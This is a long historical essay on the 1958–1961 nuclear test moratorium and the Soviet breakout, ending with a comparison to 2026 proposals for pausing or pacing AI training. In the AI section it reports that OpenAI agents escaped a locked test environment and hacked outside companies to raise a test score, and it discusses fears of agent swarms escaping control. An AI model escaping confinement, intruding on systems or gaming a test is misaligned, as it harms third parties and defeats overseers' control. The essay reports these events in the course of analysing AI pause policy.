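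Weapons development and Berlin are the best-supported explanations. Weapons development was a constant reason to test, and it grew stronger each year as designs accumulated. The designers, apart from Sakharov, were certainly willing to test, but the claim that they and the generals forced Khrushchev to resume is less secure, because almost every version of it comes from him. He made it to McCloy and again in his memoirs, and the American estimate attributes its point about military pressure to him. Sakharov describes Khrushchev telling scientists what they would do. Veselovsky remembers a more cooperative process, in which the laboratory's leaders reported that a 100-megaton bomb was possible and the government then decided.

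The Berlin crisis explains why the decision came in July 1961, and Wellerstein calls it the real instigator. Technical need does not explain the timing, since it was nearly as great a year earlier. Khrushchev's claim that he was answering Western threats is harder to accept, because Kennedy did not ask for the power to call up reservists until 25 July, fifteen days after the Kremlin meeting, and Khrushchev told McCloy on the 26th that he did not yet know what Kennedy had said. In June, Khrushchev had publicly committed himself to a treaty that he knew the West would resist, and he had very few missiles that could reach the United States. He was preparing for a confrontation he intended to provoke, which fits the "position of strength" he described to Sakharov. He did not reverse the decision after the Berlin border was closed in August, perhaps because he still wanted the treaty.

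The deadlock over inspection made the decision easier, because with no treaty in prospect Khrushchev gained little by waiting. He told McCloy that he would once have signed a test ban because he had trusted the Americans more, but that he no longer would. Khrushchev was partly responsible for the deadlock, however, so it is as much a sign that he had lost interest in the pause as a reason for ending it.

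The French tests came up in Khrushchev's private talks as well as in public statements, which suggests that the grievance was real. In private he used them mainly to argue that a treaty without France would be worthless. That was a reason not to sign a treaty rather than a reason to resume testing, and France had not tested since April.

Chinese pressure is the explanation with the least support. Khrushchev denied it to McCloy, but he would have done so even if it were true. The American analysts thought China had almost certainly urged him not to sign a test ban, but they offered no evidence that it had asked him to resume testing.

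### The records that would settle it

The records of Khrushchev's conversations with McCloy and Nehru come from his papers in the Russian State Archive of Contemporary History. The decision to resume testing should also have left formal proposals and resolutions, like those written when the Soviet leadership ended Gorbachev's moratorium. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986) argued that the pause had been politically valuable, but that the United States had tested 23 times in the meantime and further abstention might harm Soviet security. University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986), the accompanying draft decision, names the seven officials behind the proposal and approves the text of a public statement.

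The July 1961 decree, any proposal that led to it, and the minutes of the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, would show who asked for the tests, when they asked, and whether Berlin was among the reasons. To date the preparations, historians would need the orders that the nuclear ministry and the armed forces sent to the laboratories and to the test sites at Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya from 1960 onwards. An unsigned Russian history of the Novaya Zemlya site covers its commanders, its instruments and a parade held there in 1959, during the pause, but gives no date for the start of work on the 1961 tests.

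## What the Soviet Union gained by resuming first

Regardless of when it began preparing, the Soviet Union was ready to test on a large scale in September 1961, and the United States was not. Soviet crews set off 57 nuclear devices between 1 September and 4 November, compared with 83 in the nine years before the pause. Critics of the moratorium had feared a breakout of this kind. The value of the breakout depends on what Soviet designers learned and whether they would have learned less if Khrushchev had given notice.

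### Counting the series

*An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), the official American history by a Los Alamos physicist who helped run the tests, gives a smaller number: 45 shots in 65 days. American monitors numbered each Soviet explosion they identified, and their numbers rose by 45 during the series. Current lists include fourteen explosions with no American number, all of six kilotons or less and ten of them under one kiloton. The monitors apparently missed about a quarter of the series, even though all but two of the shots were in the open air. That fits Northrup's 1958 estimate that they had about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a three-kiloton shot.

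They also misjudged the yields of the Soviet tests. The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962), a panel under Hans Bethe that assessed the tests for the American government, gave yields mostly higher than those on current lists.

| Date in 1961 | Bethe's panel (megatons) | Current lists (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 16 September | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 4 October | 2.9 | 3 |
| 6 October | 4.6 | 4 |
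| 23 October | 25 | 12.5 |
| 30 October | 58 | 50 |
| 31 October | 5.1 | 5 |

The test of 30 October remains the largest nuclear explosion in history. A bomber dropped the device by parachute over Novaya Zemlya, and it exploded at a height of four kilometres. Its designers had cut the yield to half or less of the design's maximum. The Soviet Union also tested complete weapons that month. A submarine fired a nuclear missile on 20 October, and another fired a nuclear torpedo three days later.

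### The first American shots

Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen called the president's first reaction to the Soviet announcement "unprintable". After two more Soviet tests, Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, four days before Khrushchev rejected the Kennedy–Macmillan offer as a "dishonest deal". Kennedy told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, that he was not saying it was the right decision, and asked, "Who the hell knows?"

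The order to prepare had gone out on 31 August. General Austin Betts, who directed weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, set a target of 14 September for the first shot and told the laboratories that meeting it mattered more than collecting data. On the day the Soviet Union resumed testing, Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos replied that his senior staff thought this "appears insane", and that it would be a national blunder if the Soviet Union tricked the United States into testing first.

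Ogle describes the problems the haste caused. The Livermore laboratory fired the first American shot, Antler, in a Nevada tunnel on 15 September. Within minutes radioactive debris poured out of the tunnel mouth, and Livermore lost nearly all its data. The contamination also closed the tunnel complex, the only Nevada site suitable for yields of up to 100 kilotons. Clean-up workers reached their radiation limit after about three days each. Los Alamos could have fired its own device by 11 September, but Kennedy wanted the more noticeable Livermore shot to go first and did not want two shots on one day, so Los Alamos waited until the 16th. Its shot, in a vertical hole, leaked only a little gas.

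Later that month Betts passed on the president's wish for a faster pace. The board that planned the Nevada tests replied that testing could not go faster and that the existing schedule was already optimistic. The main cable supplier was working at full capacity, and the laboratories had too few usable sites.

### Eight months to the open air

Kennedy took longer to approve atmospheric tests. The laboratories and the Air Force soon proposed that, within weeks, aircraft drop a few existing weapons with minimal instruments, but this never happened. In a practice run, a dummy bomb containing only conventional explosives went off 3,000 feet below the aircraft instead of 3,000 feet above the ground, and the Joint Chiefs lost much of their enthusiasm for the plan.

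On 2 November, according to TIME's *The Atom* (1961), Kennedy announced preparations for atmospheric tests and said that in total military strength the United States "would not trade places with any nation on earth". Each test would have to produce important information that the country could not reasonably get another way, with as little fallout as practical. He wanted the series ready by 1 March 1962 and finished within three months.

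Kennedy did not commit to testing until 2 March, and the series began in late April. The choice of site also caused delay. The old Pacific proving ground at Eniwetok was in a territory the United States administered for the United Nations, and a State Department list of documents records Dean Rusk's concern in October about reopening it. The Americans turned to Britain's Christmas Island, where they dropped 24 devices from aircraft without serious trouble.

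The high-altitude tests at Johnston Island went badly. One Thor missile broke up in flight in June and scattered debris over the island. Another caught fire on its launch pad in July, and the safety officer destroyed it, contaminating the pad with plutonium. A third failed in October. Kennedy had wanted the series finished in three months, but it took more than six and ended on 3 November.

### How readiness lapsed

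Ogle traces the decline in US readiness for atmospheric testing to early 1959. By April of that year the Atomic Energy Commission, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House had separately concluded that any future tests would take place underground or in space, and they gave atmospheric testing little attention or money. A study group recommended cutting the military task force that ran the Pacific tests by 80 per cent and eliminating its scientific group. The scientific group, which had run the technical side of overseas tests for ten years, disbanded on 31 August 1959. Ogle thought this was possibly the most serious step in the decline. The task force itself closed on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

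American officials knew roughly what they were giving up. They kept Eniwetok on "minimum maintenance", meaning that full-scale tests could resume within a year of an order, and thought this more than adequate. When the order came, the Americans took less than six months. That was faster than planned, but officials had made the plan assuming that they would never need to hurry.

Nevada was better prepared. Work on a nuclear rocket, on detecting underground explosions and on using nuclear explosions for excavation had kept contractors employed there, and most of the experienced test staff had stayed. Ogle's editors, who wrote the epilogue after his death, say the United States could resume underground testing more easily in late 1961 than a year earlier, but they attribute this to luck. Much of the construction money had gone into tunnels, but the weapons laboratories would soon need vertical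 holes.

These accounts weaken the critics' claim that the pause cost the laboratories much of their staff. Robert Thorn, deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that the weapons programme had lost many people because of the moratorium, but he was arguing against a test ban and gave no figure in the passage the editors quote. He may also have meant the designers, while Ogle was describing the people who ran the tests.

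Secrecy also hampered American preparations. In the summer of 1961 Betts was instructed to do nothing the press could pick up, and he saw no quiet way to drill the holes Los Alamos wanted. Reporters toured the site on 8 July anyway and wrote about work on two tunnel complexes. Everyone involved knew that special cable would take months to obtain, yet at the end of August officials were still planning the purchase. Buying it early would have been cheap and hardly provocative.

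### What Soviet designers learned

Bethe's panel concluded in January 1962 that the tests showed "a highly sophisticated nuclear weapons technology". It estimated that twelve of the devices yielded between 1.5 and 5 megatons. Three of these looked like proof tests of devices from 1958, a fourth closely resembled another 1958 device, and at least two more were modest but significant improvements on that year's work. So half of the twelve came from a backlog that the pause had delayed. Three others left debris markedly different from the rest, which suggests newer designs.

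More than half of the small fission weapons whose debris the Americans collected showed signs of boosting, which saves uranium and plutonium. The panel thought the Soviet Union would need more tests to match the lightest American warheads.

The first press reports were gloomier. TIME's *The Atom*, an account of the National Security Council meeting that reviewed the results, reported giant Soviet strides, especially in missile defence, and described Kennedy's advisers as glum. Kennedy asked them what they had expected after so many Soviet tests.

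CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963) estimated how many kilotons each country could get from a pound of thermonuclear warhead before the 1961 tests and after the 1962 tests. The agency prepared the briefing for its director days before the three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

| Warhead weight (pounds) | US before | US after | USSR before | USSR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
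| 600 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 4,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 6,000 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | no modern design known | 2.9 |
| 25,000 | no modern design known | no modern design known | no modern design known | 4.0 |

The Soviet Union improved in every weight class that has a figure for both dates. It overtook the United States at 6,000 pounds and led by a wider margin in the heavier classes. But at 2,000 pounds, the American yield went from about a tenth higher than the Soviet yield to nearly double it. Most of the warheads that mattered to the Americans were light, because their missiles were small. Bradbury and his colleague Carson Mark had predicted in July 1961 that more testing might double the yield per pound of the larger American weapons, and their prediction was nearly right.

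The table covers two years of testing by both countries, so it does not show what the Soviet Union gained in autumn 1961 alone. It probably also overstates Soviet progress. The CIA said its estimates tended to credit the Soviet side with the most the data allowed, and put its error for large yields at 20 to 30 per cent. The 25-megaton estimate for the 23 October test was about double the figure on current lists.

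### Whether the balance moved

New warhead designs matter militarily once they are on missiles or aircraft. In July 1963 the SS-7, the main long-range missile the Soviet Union was deploying, still carried a three-megaton warhead that the CIA traced to tests from 1958 or earlier. The new tests would allow the Soviet Union to fit a warhead with about twice that yield, but it had apparently not done so yet.

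The giant bomb was less useful than it looked. The agency knew of no Soviet missile that could carry a 100-megaton version between continents, so only a slow bomber could deliver it. The bomb's size also helped little against missiles in concrete silos. The briefing estimated that 1.2 megatons would severely damage a Minuteman silo from 0.43 miles away and 100 megatons from 1.9 miles. The distance grows with the cube root of the yield, so 83 times the yield gives about 4.4 times the distance. A missile that landed closer could do the same damage with a far smaller warhead, and the agency thought improving accuracy was more promising.

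Missile defence was the most worrying subject in 1961. In 1963 the agency judged that neither country had enough data to be confident of any missile defence system. By then the Soviet Union had carried out six tests above 100,000 feet and the United States had carried out ten.

The US government reached similar conclusions about the later Soviet tests. The NSAM 205 Committee (1963), named after the presidential memorandum that created it, found in February that advances in sub-megaton weapons during the 1962 series were not of major military significance. In August the NSAM 205 Committee (1963) said much the same about small fission weapons, though it noted that the Soviet Union now had improved warheads for the battlefield and defence. These findings concern the second Soviet series, so they do not settle what the first achieved, but they suggest no decisive shift.

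### The price

According to current lists, the 1961 series released nearly 90 megatons, more than half of it in one explosion. Fusion supplied about 97 per cent of that bomb's energy, so it was unusually clean for its size. Its fission yield was still about 1.5 megatons, more than John McCone's 1958 compromise would have allowed each side in a year.

The Soviet resumption set off a second round of testing, which produced more fallout. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the American series would have much less than half the yield of the Soviet one and produce far less fallout. But the Soviet Union then began another series, and by early October 1962 the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962) put that series' total so far at 130 megatons. The White House (1961) had called the Soviet decision to resume "a hazard to every human being throughout the world". The statement was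 propaganda, but after almost three years without large atmospheric tests, there were two years of very heavy ones.

International condemnation hurt Khrushchev less than American officials might have hoped. India, Japan, Britain, France and West Germany condemned the announcement within a day or two. On 27 October the General Assembly asked the Soviet Union not to explode its 50-megaton bomb, but the Soviets exploded it three days later. When Stevenson said that the United States had been ahead in the propaganda battle, Kennedy answered, "I don't hear of any windows broken because of the Soviet decision." He thought the neutral countries had been terrible. In December Bethe warned him that any propaganda advantage would vanish once the United States tested in the atmosphere. The critics were therefore largely right that a closed state could leave first without suffering much for it. Khrushchev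 lost more by freeing the Americans to test, and they made good use of that freedom, as Sakharov had warned him they would.

### The promise to stay ready

When the Senate considered the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the Joint Chiefs insisted on four safeguards, and Kennedy's administration promised them. The country would keep strong weapons laboratories, go on testing underground, improve its monitoring of other countries, and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it. The promise to stay ready, known as Safeguard C, was the direct American response to the risk of breakout. It also tested Kennedy's claim, made the year before, that a free society could not keep its laboratories on standby.

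The arrangement worked for about a decade, at least in rehearsal. The Air Force set up a unit at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico and supplied B-52 bombers to drop the devices, aircraft to sample the clouds, and three NC-135s that engineers turned into flying laboratories. Scientists from the weapons laboratories flew practice missions with the crews. They also realised that their instruments suited astronomy, and from 1965 they flew to observe solar eclipses, which gave skilled people real work between exercises.

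Then the threat faded and funding declined. The Air Force withdrew its support, President Gerald Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard, and the programme ended in 1975. Ogle's editors, two of whom had worked on the programme, concluded that as resumption seemed less likely, readiness became harder and eventually impossible to maintain. They recommended keeping the essential people busy on related work that was useful in itself, as the rocket and detection projects in Nevada had done by accident. A government that relies on readiness to deter breakout therefore has to give it the most attention when nobody expects a breakout, which the Americans managed to do for twelve years.

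### Surprise or testing

If Khrushchev had announced in March 1961 that he would test in September, his designers would still have fired the same devices and learned the same things. The improved warheads, the boosted fission weapons and the lead in heavy bombs all came from testing, so the Soviet Union would have gained them even with advance notice.

Six months' notice of the Soviet tests would have given the Americans time to prepare. In September 1961 the Nevada planning board estimated that a short series of air drops with instruments on the ground would take two and a half to three months to prepare, and a continuing programme six to nine. The notice would have been long enough for the short series and perhaps the continuing programme, as well as for the cable and the holes in Nevada. It would probably have saved much of the data lost in the first tunnel. But Kennedy did not commit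 himself to atmospheric tests until six months after the Soviet resumption, and he might have hesitated just as long with a warning.

Surprise therefore gave the Soviet Union a head start of less than eight months in atmospheric testing, and Kennedy's hesitation may account for part of that. The Soviet government did little with the time. Its next atmospheric series began only in August 1962, more than three months after the Americans started theirs, and its main new missile still carried an old warhead in 1963. The military gain from surprise was small, and most of the Soviet Union's gains came from the tests themselves.

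The Soviet Union might have gained more if its first results had quickly led to something usable. A warhead that made missile defence work might have qualified, which is partly why the reports of autumn 1961 frightened Washington. But even with such a warhead, the Soviets would have needed missiles, radars and years of construction to protect a city, and the Americans would have resumed testing long before then.

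## Whether the comparison with AI training holds

The history of the moratorium can guide an AI pause only to the extent that a training run resembles a nuclear test. In 2026, people who argued over slowing AI down often meant different things by "slowing down".

### What a pause in training would stop

A developer makes an AI model through a training run, a very large computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers. The run begins with a long stage called pretraining, followed by shorter stages that shape the model's behaviour. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its time. After training, the developer can copy the model and run it for customers, and running it is called inference.

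Most proposals for a pause would stop training but allow inference to continue. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary argument on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause explains that people could keep using today's AI while companies stopped training new models. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) writes that a company could stop only its frontier training runs, or could also stop the smaller experiments that aim to make models more capable. The 1958 moratorium was closer to the first, narrower version, since it stopped explosions but left the weapons designers at work.

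Most company leaders prefer the word "pacing", which means something weaker than a pause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used it for a rate of progress that leaves enough time to make each model safe. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was not writing on its behalf, uses a broader term, "capability restraint", for the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he treats it as one of three things the world needs, along with progress in safety research and good ways of measuring risk.

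### Who asked for what in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

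A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance ..." for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, and the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but it put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

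By September Amodei thought that point had come, because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI and because he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits together, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed him but policymakers' reactions were mixed. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought that competition between the companies could make a slowdown unlikely.

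In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) suggested a law under which developers could not use a much stronger new model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that developers could build it safely.

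Critics who wanted a longer slowdown responded within days. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argued in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that if six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, the 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days in all. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the waiting period but thought that safety would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concluded in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that any slowdown long enough to matter would probably need an international agreement.

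The critics also disagreed over whether a company should stop alone. Supporters of "SURA" (stop unilaterally, raise awareness) thought it should. Alexander opposed making that the main strategy, though Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledged in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that he still supported a global pause. Alexander wanted to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build up a lead and use it for safety work at the last moment. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that every racer believes it is the good one, and that in practice this plan and an openly nationalist race amount to the same thing.

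| Position | What would stop | If rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the July letter | Nothing yet | The letter is a request for tools, so the question does not arise |
| Amodei | Use of each new frontier model for AI research, for 60–90 days by law | Anthropic waits 14 days anyway |
| Irving | One company's frontier training, perhaps its capability research too | The company resumes training |
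| Lifland | AI research and development as soon as possible, then talks with China | If talks fail, resume as slowly as possible without losing to China |
| Häggström | The building of superintelligent AI | Stop anyway |

Washington and Beijing had not gone nearly as far. In September the White House hosted a Chinese state visit and took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in a footnote. A hotline lets one government warn another that something has gone wrong, but it does not require either to stop anything.

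Irving's plan most resembles what the nuclear powers did in 1958. Under it, a company announces a stop, defines it on its own terms and resumes if nobody follows. Irving also saw that a company promising to stop only if others do must act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. Eisenhower met the same difficulty in the first week of the moratorium. After the two Soviet tests of November 1958, he decided to wait and see.

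### Nuclear tests in the AI debate

Direct uses of the 1958–1961 moratorium in the AI debate are hard to find. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, comes closest, but he starts with the 1963 negotiations, when Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington had reduced its demand to seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argued that each number was a government's judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not a figure produced by a seismologist.

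Daley then imagined an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, meaning computing power. He expected such an agreement to suffer from a feedback loop:

1. Monitors need data from inside a computing centre to check a declaration, and the same data can reveal military work or trade secrets.
2. The inspected country fears spying and restricts the data.
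3. The other country is left with doubts, and domestic opponents use them to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, so the fear of spying grows.

Better technology might not help, because an AI system that can detect a forbidden training run can also infer other secrets from the same records. Daley compares the third step to decoupling. The effect was real, but opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy to achieve, while supporters stressed that it would be hard and that getting caught would have serious consequences.

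The history of the moratorium supports Daley's point about politics. In 1961 Komer and McNamara worried about the same undetectable tests but disagreed about how much they mattered. But Daley limits the comparison to methods of verification. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, and he doubts that an AI race, which might leave one side with a lasting monopoly, offers the same basis for agreement.

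Other writers use nuclear history more loosely. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* recommends arms control as a model for governing AI, with declared thresholds and crisis channels, but asks whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not verify. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. KASU's radio item *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) looks to a pause in scientific research instead.

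*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that an American president who takes superintelligence seriously will have to decide quickly, with no time for a long negotiation. That would make the 1958 moratorium more relevant than its absence from the debate suggests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to come into force. In 1958 the nuclear powers stopped testing seven months after the Soviet decree, without a treaty.

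Daley's points about inspection and thresholds come from the AI debate, as does the contrast between visible explosions and hidden training runs. The other parallels with the moratorium are inferences from the historical record, and few people have argued over them yet.

### Explosions and data centres

In the 1950s American aircraft in international airspace collected debris from Soviet nuclear tests without Soviet permission. A training run releases nothing comparable. Outsiders can see the building, its power supply and its cooling equipment, but Daley points out that the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products or military programmes. Seismologists had a similar difficulty telling underground tests from earthquakes.

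The LessWrong post *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* calls a pause "meaningless" if nobody can detect cheating, and contrasts AI development with nuclear tests, which it says are nearly impossible to hide today. This slightly overstates the contrast, since the worldwide monitoring network would probably miss a well-muffled one-kiloton explosion. The moratorium is also a counterexample to the general claim that a pause is meaningless if cheating can't be detected, since as far as anyone knows it held without reliable detection of small underground tests.

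Sceptics reasonably point out that to test in secret, the Soviet Union would have had to explode bombs underground, which it had not yet tried. An AI developer could cheat with the staff and machines it already had, in a building that everyone expected to be busy. The moratorium's clean record is therefore weaker evidence that AI developers would resist training in secret than it seems.

Advocates of a pause can point out that an explosion reveals a breach only once it is over, while a large training run lasts weeks or months and needs many chips, a great deal of power and a large staff. Daley thinks such a run can produce evidence before the model is finished. Company employees are another source of evidence. In 2026, more than a thousand of them signed a public letter about their employers' work, which nobody at a Soviet test site could have done. Employees are a much less useful source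 in a military programme or in a country where speaking out is dangerous.

A country cheating on the test moratorium would have needed a series of tests, each adding to the risk of exposure, while an AI developer might need only one successful secret training run. The developer would have to hide the run for its whole length, but the finished model would fit on a few storage drives.

### Defining the forbidden act

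A nuclear explosion can be measured by its yield, but the governments of 1958 never agreed on how much yield made an experiment a test, and the United States later secretly raised its own limit.

AI training also has a convenient measure, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to limit this number and to check the limit by tracking chips. But the danger comes from what a model can do, and better algorithms let a developer build a stronger model with the same number of operations. If, for illustration, algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after 34 months, the length of the moratorium, a run at the legal limit would match one that used about seven times as many operations at the start (2 to the power of 34/12 is roughly 7.1).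 Daley adds that some models become more capable when they use more computation on each answer, without a new training run.

The American seismic threshold of 1960 had a similar flaw, because an explosion of a given magnitude had a much smaller yield in Soviet rock than in Nevada. A compute limit would likewise restrict a developer with worse algorithms more, and neither side could easily tell how much more, because companies keep their best methods secret.

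Irving answers part of this objection. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. This would make a pause quicker to start, as it did in 1958, but each company would decide what its own promise meant. That is already true of Anthropic's 14-day wait, which applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", because for now Anthropic decides which models those are.

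### What would keep advancing

Nuclear designers kept working through the moratorium but could not fully confirm new designs without testing them. An AI developer in a narrow pause could do much more, including running small experiments, collecting data, installing chips and using its existing models to speed up all of this work.

Lifland and his colleagues have tried to quantify the difference. Their model has separate milestones for the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

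| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 60–90 day wait before using each new model for AI research | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

By contrast, putting off one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to a median estimate with wide uncertainty. The estimate comes from a group that wants a much longer slowdown and thinks this figure is slightly too low. Even if the delay were several times longer, pausing training alone would slow progress only a little.

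Sceptics can conclude that a narrow pause mostly lets progress build up until the pause ends, as the burst of tests in 1961 and 1962 suggests. Advocates can draw the lesson that a pause must also cover research, which is why Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Including research would make it even harder to define what is banned, since a small experiment in an office looks like any other computing job.

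The effect on safety work is disputed too. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, cannot flourish while work on capabilities stands still. Its main evidence is that before OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general AI system to study and relied on theory and toy experiments. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

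Amodei's argument seems the stronger one for a pause that leaves existing models running, at least for a year or two. It gets weaker as researchers run out of things to learn from those models. The moratorium is a warning about exceptions for safety work, because the safety experiments at Los Alamos also rebuilt some of the laboratory's ability to test. Disputes over the definition of an AI pause would probably start with such exceptions.

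### Companies, and those who do not join

In 1958 three governments owned or controlled all the relevant laboratories. In 2026 several American companies compete at the frontier, and Amodei says they are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). These companies answer to investors and customers as well as to their government. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and The Straits Times saw the company's choice of 14 days, when Amodei recommended at least 60, as a sign of the pressure to keep up.

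More parties mean more chances for somebody to leave, and some kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult without government help, as Amodei noted. But companies are easier to control than states. Congress can bind every company in the United States, whereas no authority stood above Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Companies can also be more open. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit evaluator, examine its models and safety practices. The Soviet Union refused to give inspectors that kind of access throughout the moratorium.

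Companies care about blame too, because it might hurt their hiring. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and says those firms then became much more interested in that practice. If he is right, a company that broke a popular pause might lose some of the scarce people it needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this influence makes up for the harm of leading, because a company that leads to set an example also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI.

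Developers outside an AI pause would be stronger competitors than France, which was years behind the Americans in nuclear weapons. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, whose post *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) was sponsored by an AI company, considers them the deciding factor. He thinks trailing companies would catch up if the leaders paused, and that every company would then take more risks because any that was careful could fall behind.

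A pause that left existing models in service might even help outsiders catch up. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and Amodei has called for a crackdown on doing this at industrial scale. France had no comparable way to improve its bombs by observing the American stockpile. Advocates of a pause can reply that copying the leaders brings an outsider up to their level but not past it, so the leaders would lose their lead but the most dangerous models would not appear much sooner. That reply holds only for outsiders who depend on copying, because a well-funded rival with its own chips and researchers could continue past the point where the leaders stopped.

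### What each pause was meant to prevent

Nuclear tests did direct harm by spreading fallout, which scientists could measure. Training a model harms few people directly. Most of the danger lies in what the finished system might do, which is harder to measure beforehand, and experts disagree about it. The LessWrong sceptic notes that, among the scientists often called godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fear disaster and Yann LeCun does not.

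The OpenAI incident gave the public something closer to the case of the Lucky Dragon, the Japanese fishing boat caught in nuclear test fallout in 1954, because it was a visible accident with an identifiable cause. But it hurt nobody, and Amodei had to explain why a stronger swarm of the same kind could do enormous damage.

Warheads also had physical limits, and near them better designs mattered little. The LessWrong sceptic adds that nobody wants a bomb that would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but that developers would never consider an AI intelligent enough. This is a serious objection to the comparison, because a country that was behind in 1958 could expect to catch up eventually and so could risk waiting, but a country that thinks the first superintelligence will decide everything cannot take that risk.

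The same difference can be an argument for restraint. Fallout from a Soviet test fell on everyone, but only the Soviet Union gained the military benefit. An AI system that escaped control would threaten its own developer first, as OpenAI found on a small scale in July. A government that believed this would have its own reason to stop, whatever its rivals did, and less to gain from cheating. Lifland's plan depends on something like this, since he wants the United States to pause first partly to show China that it is serious. So far the companies' leaders believe in the danger enough to slow down a little, and Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

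### Which findings carry over

| Finding from 1958–1961 | Does it apply to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame can hold a pause together after trust has gone | In part | Rivals must be able to see who broke it |
| Parties that define the forbidden act for themselves loosen the definition | Yes, more strongly | Compute is a poorer measure than yield |
| A party can prepare to leave without breaking its promise | Yes, more strongly | Chips and data have many permitted uses |
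| A capable outsider undermines the bargain | Yes, more strongly | AI outsiders are much closer to the frontier |
| Readiness to resume decays | Mostly not | Developers would keep their staff and machines busy with customers and research |
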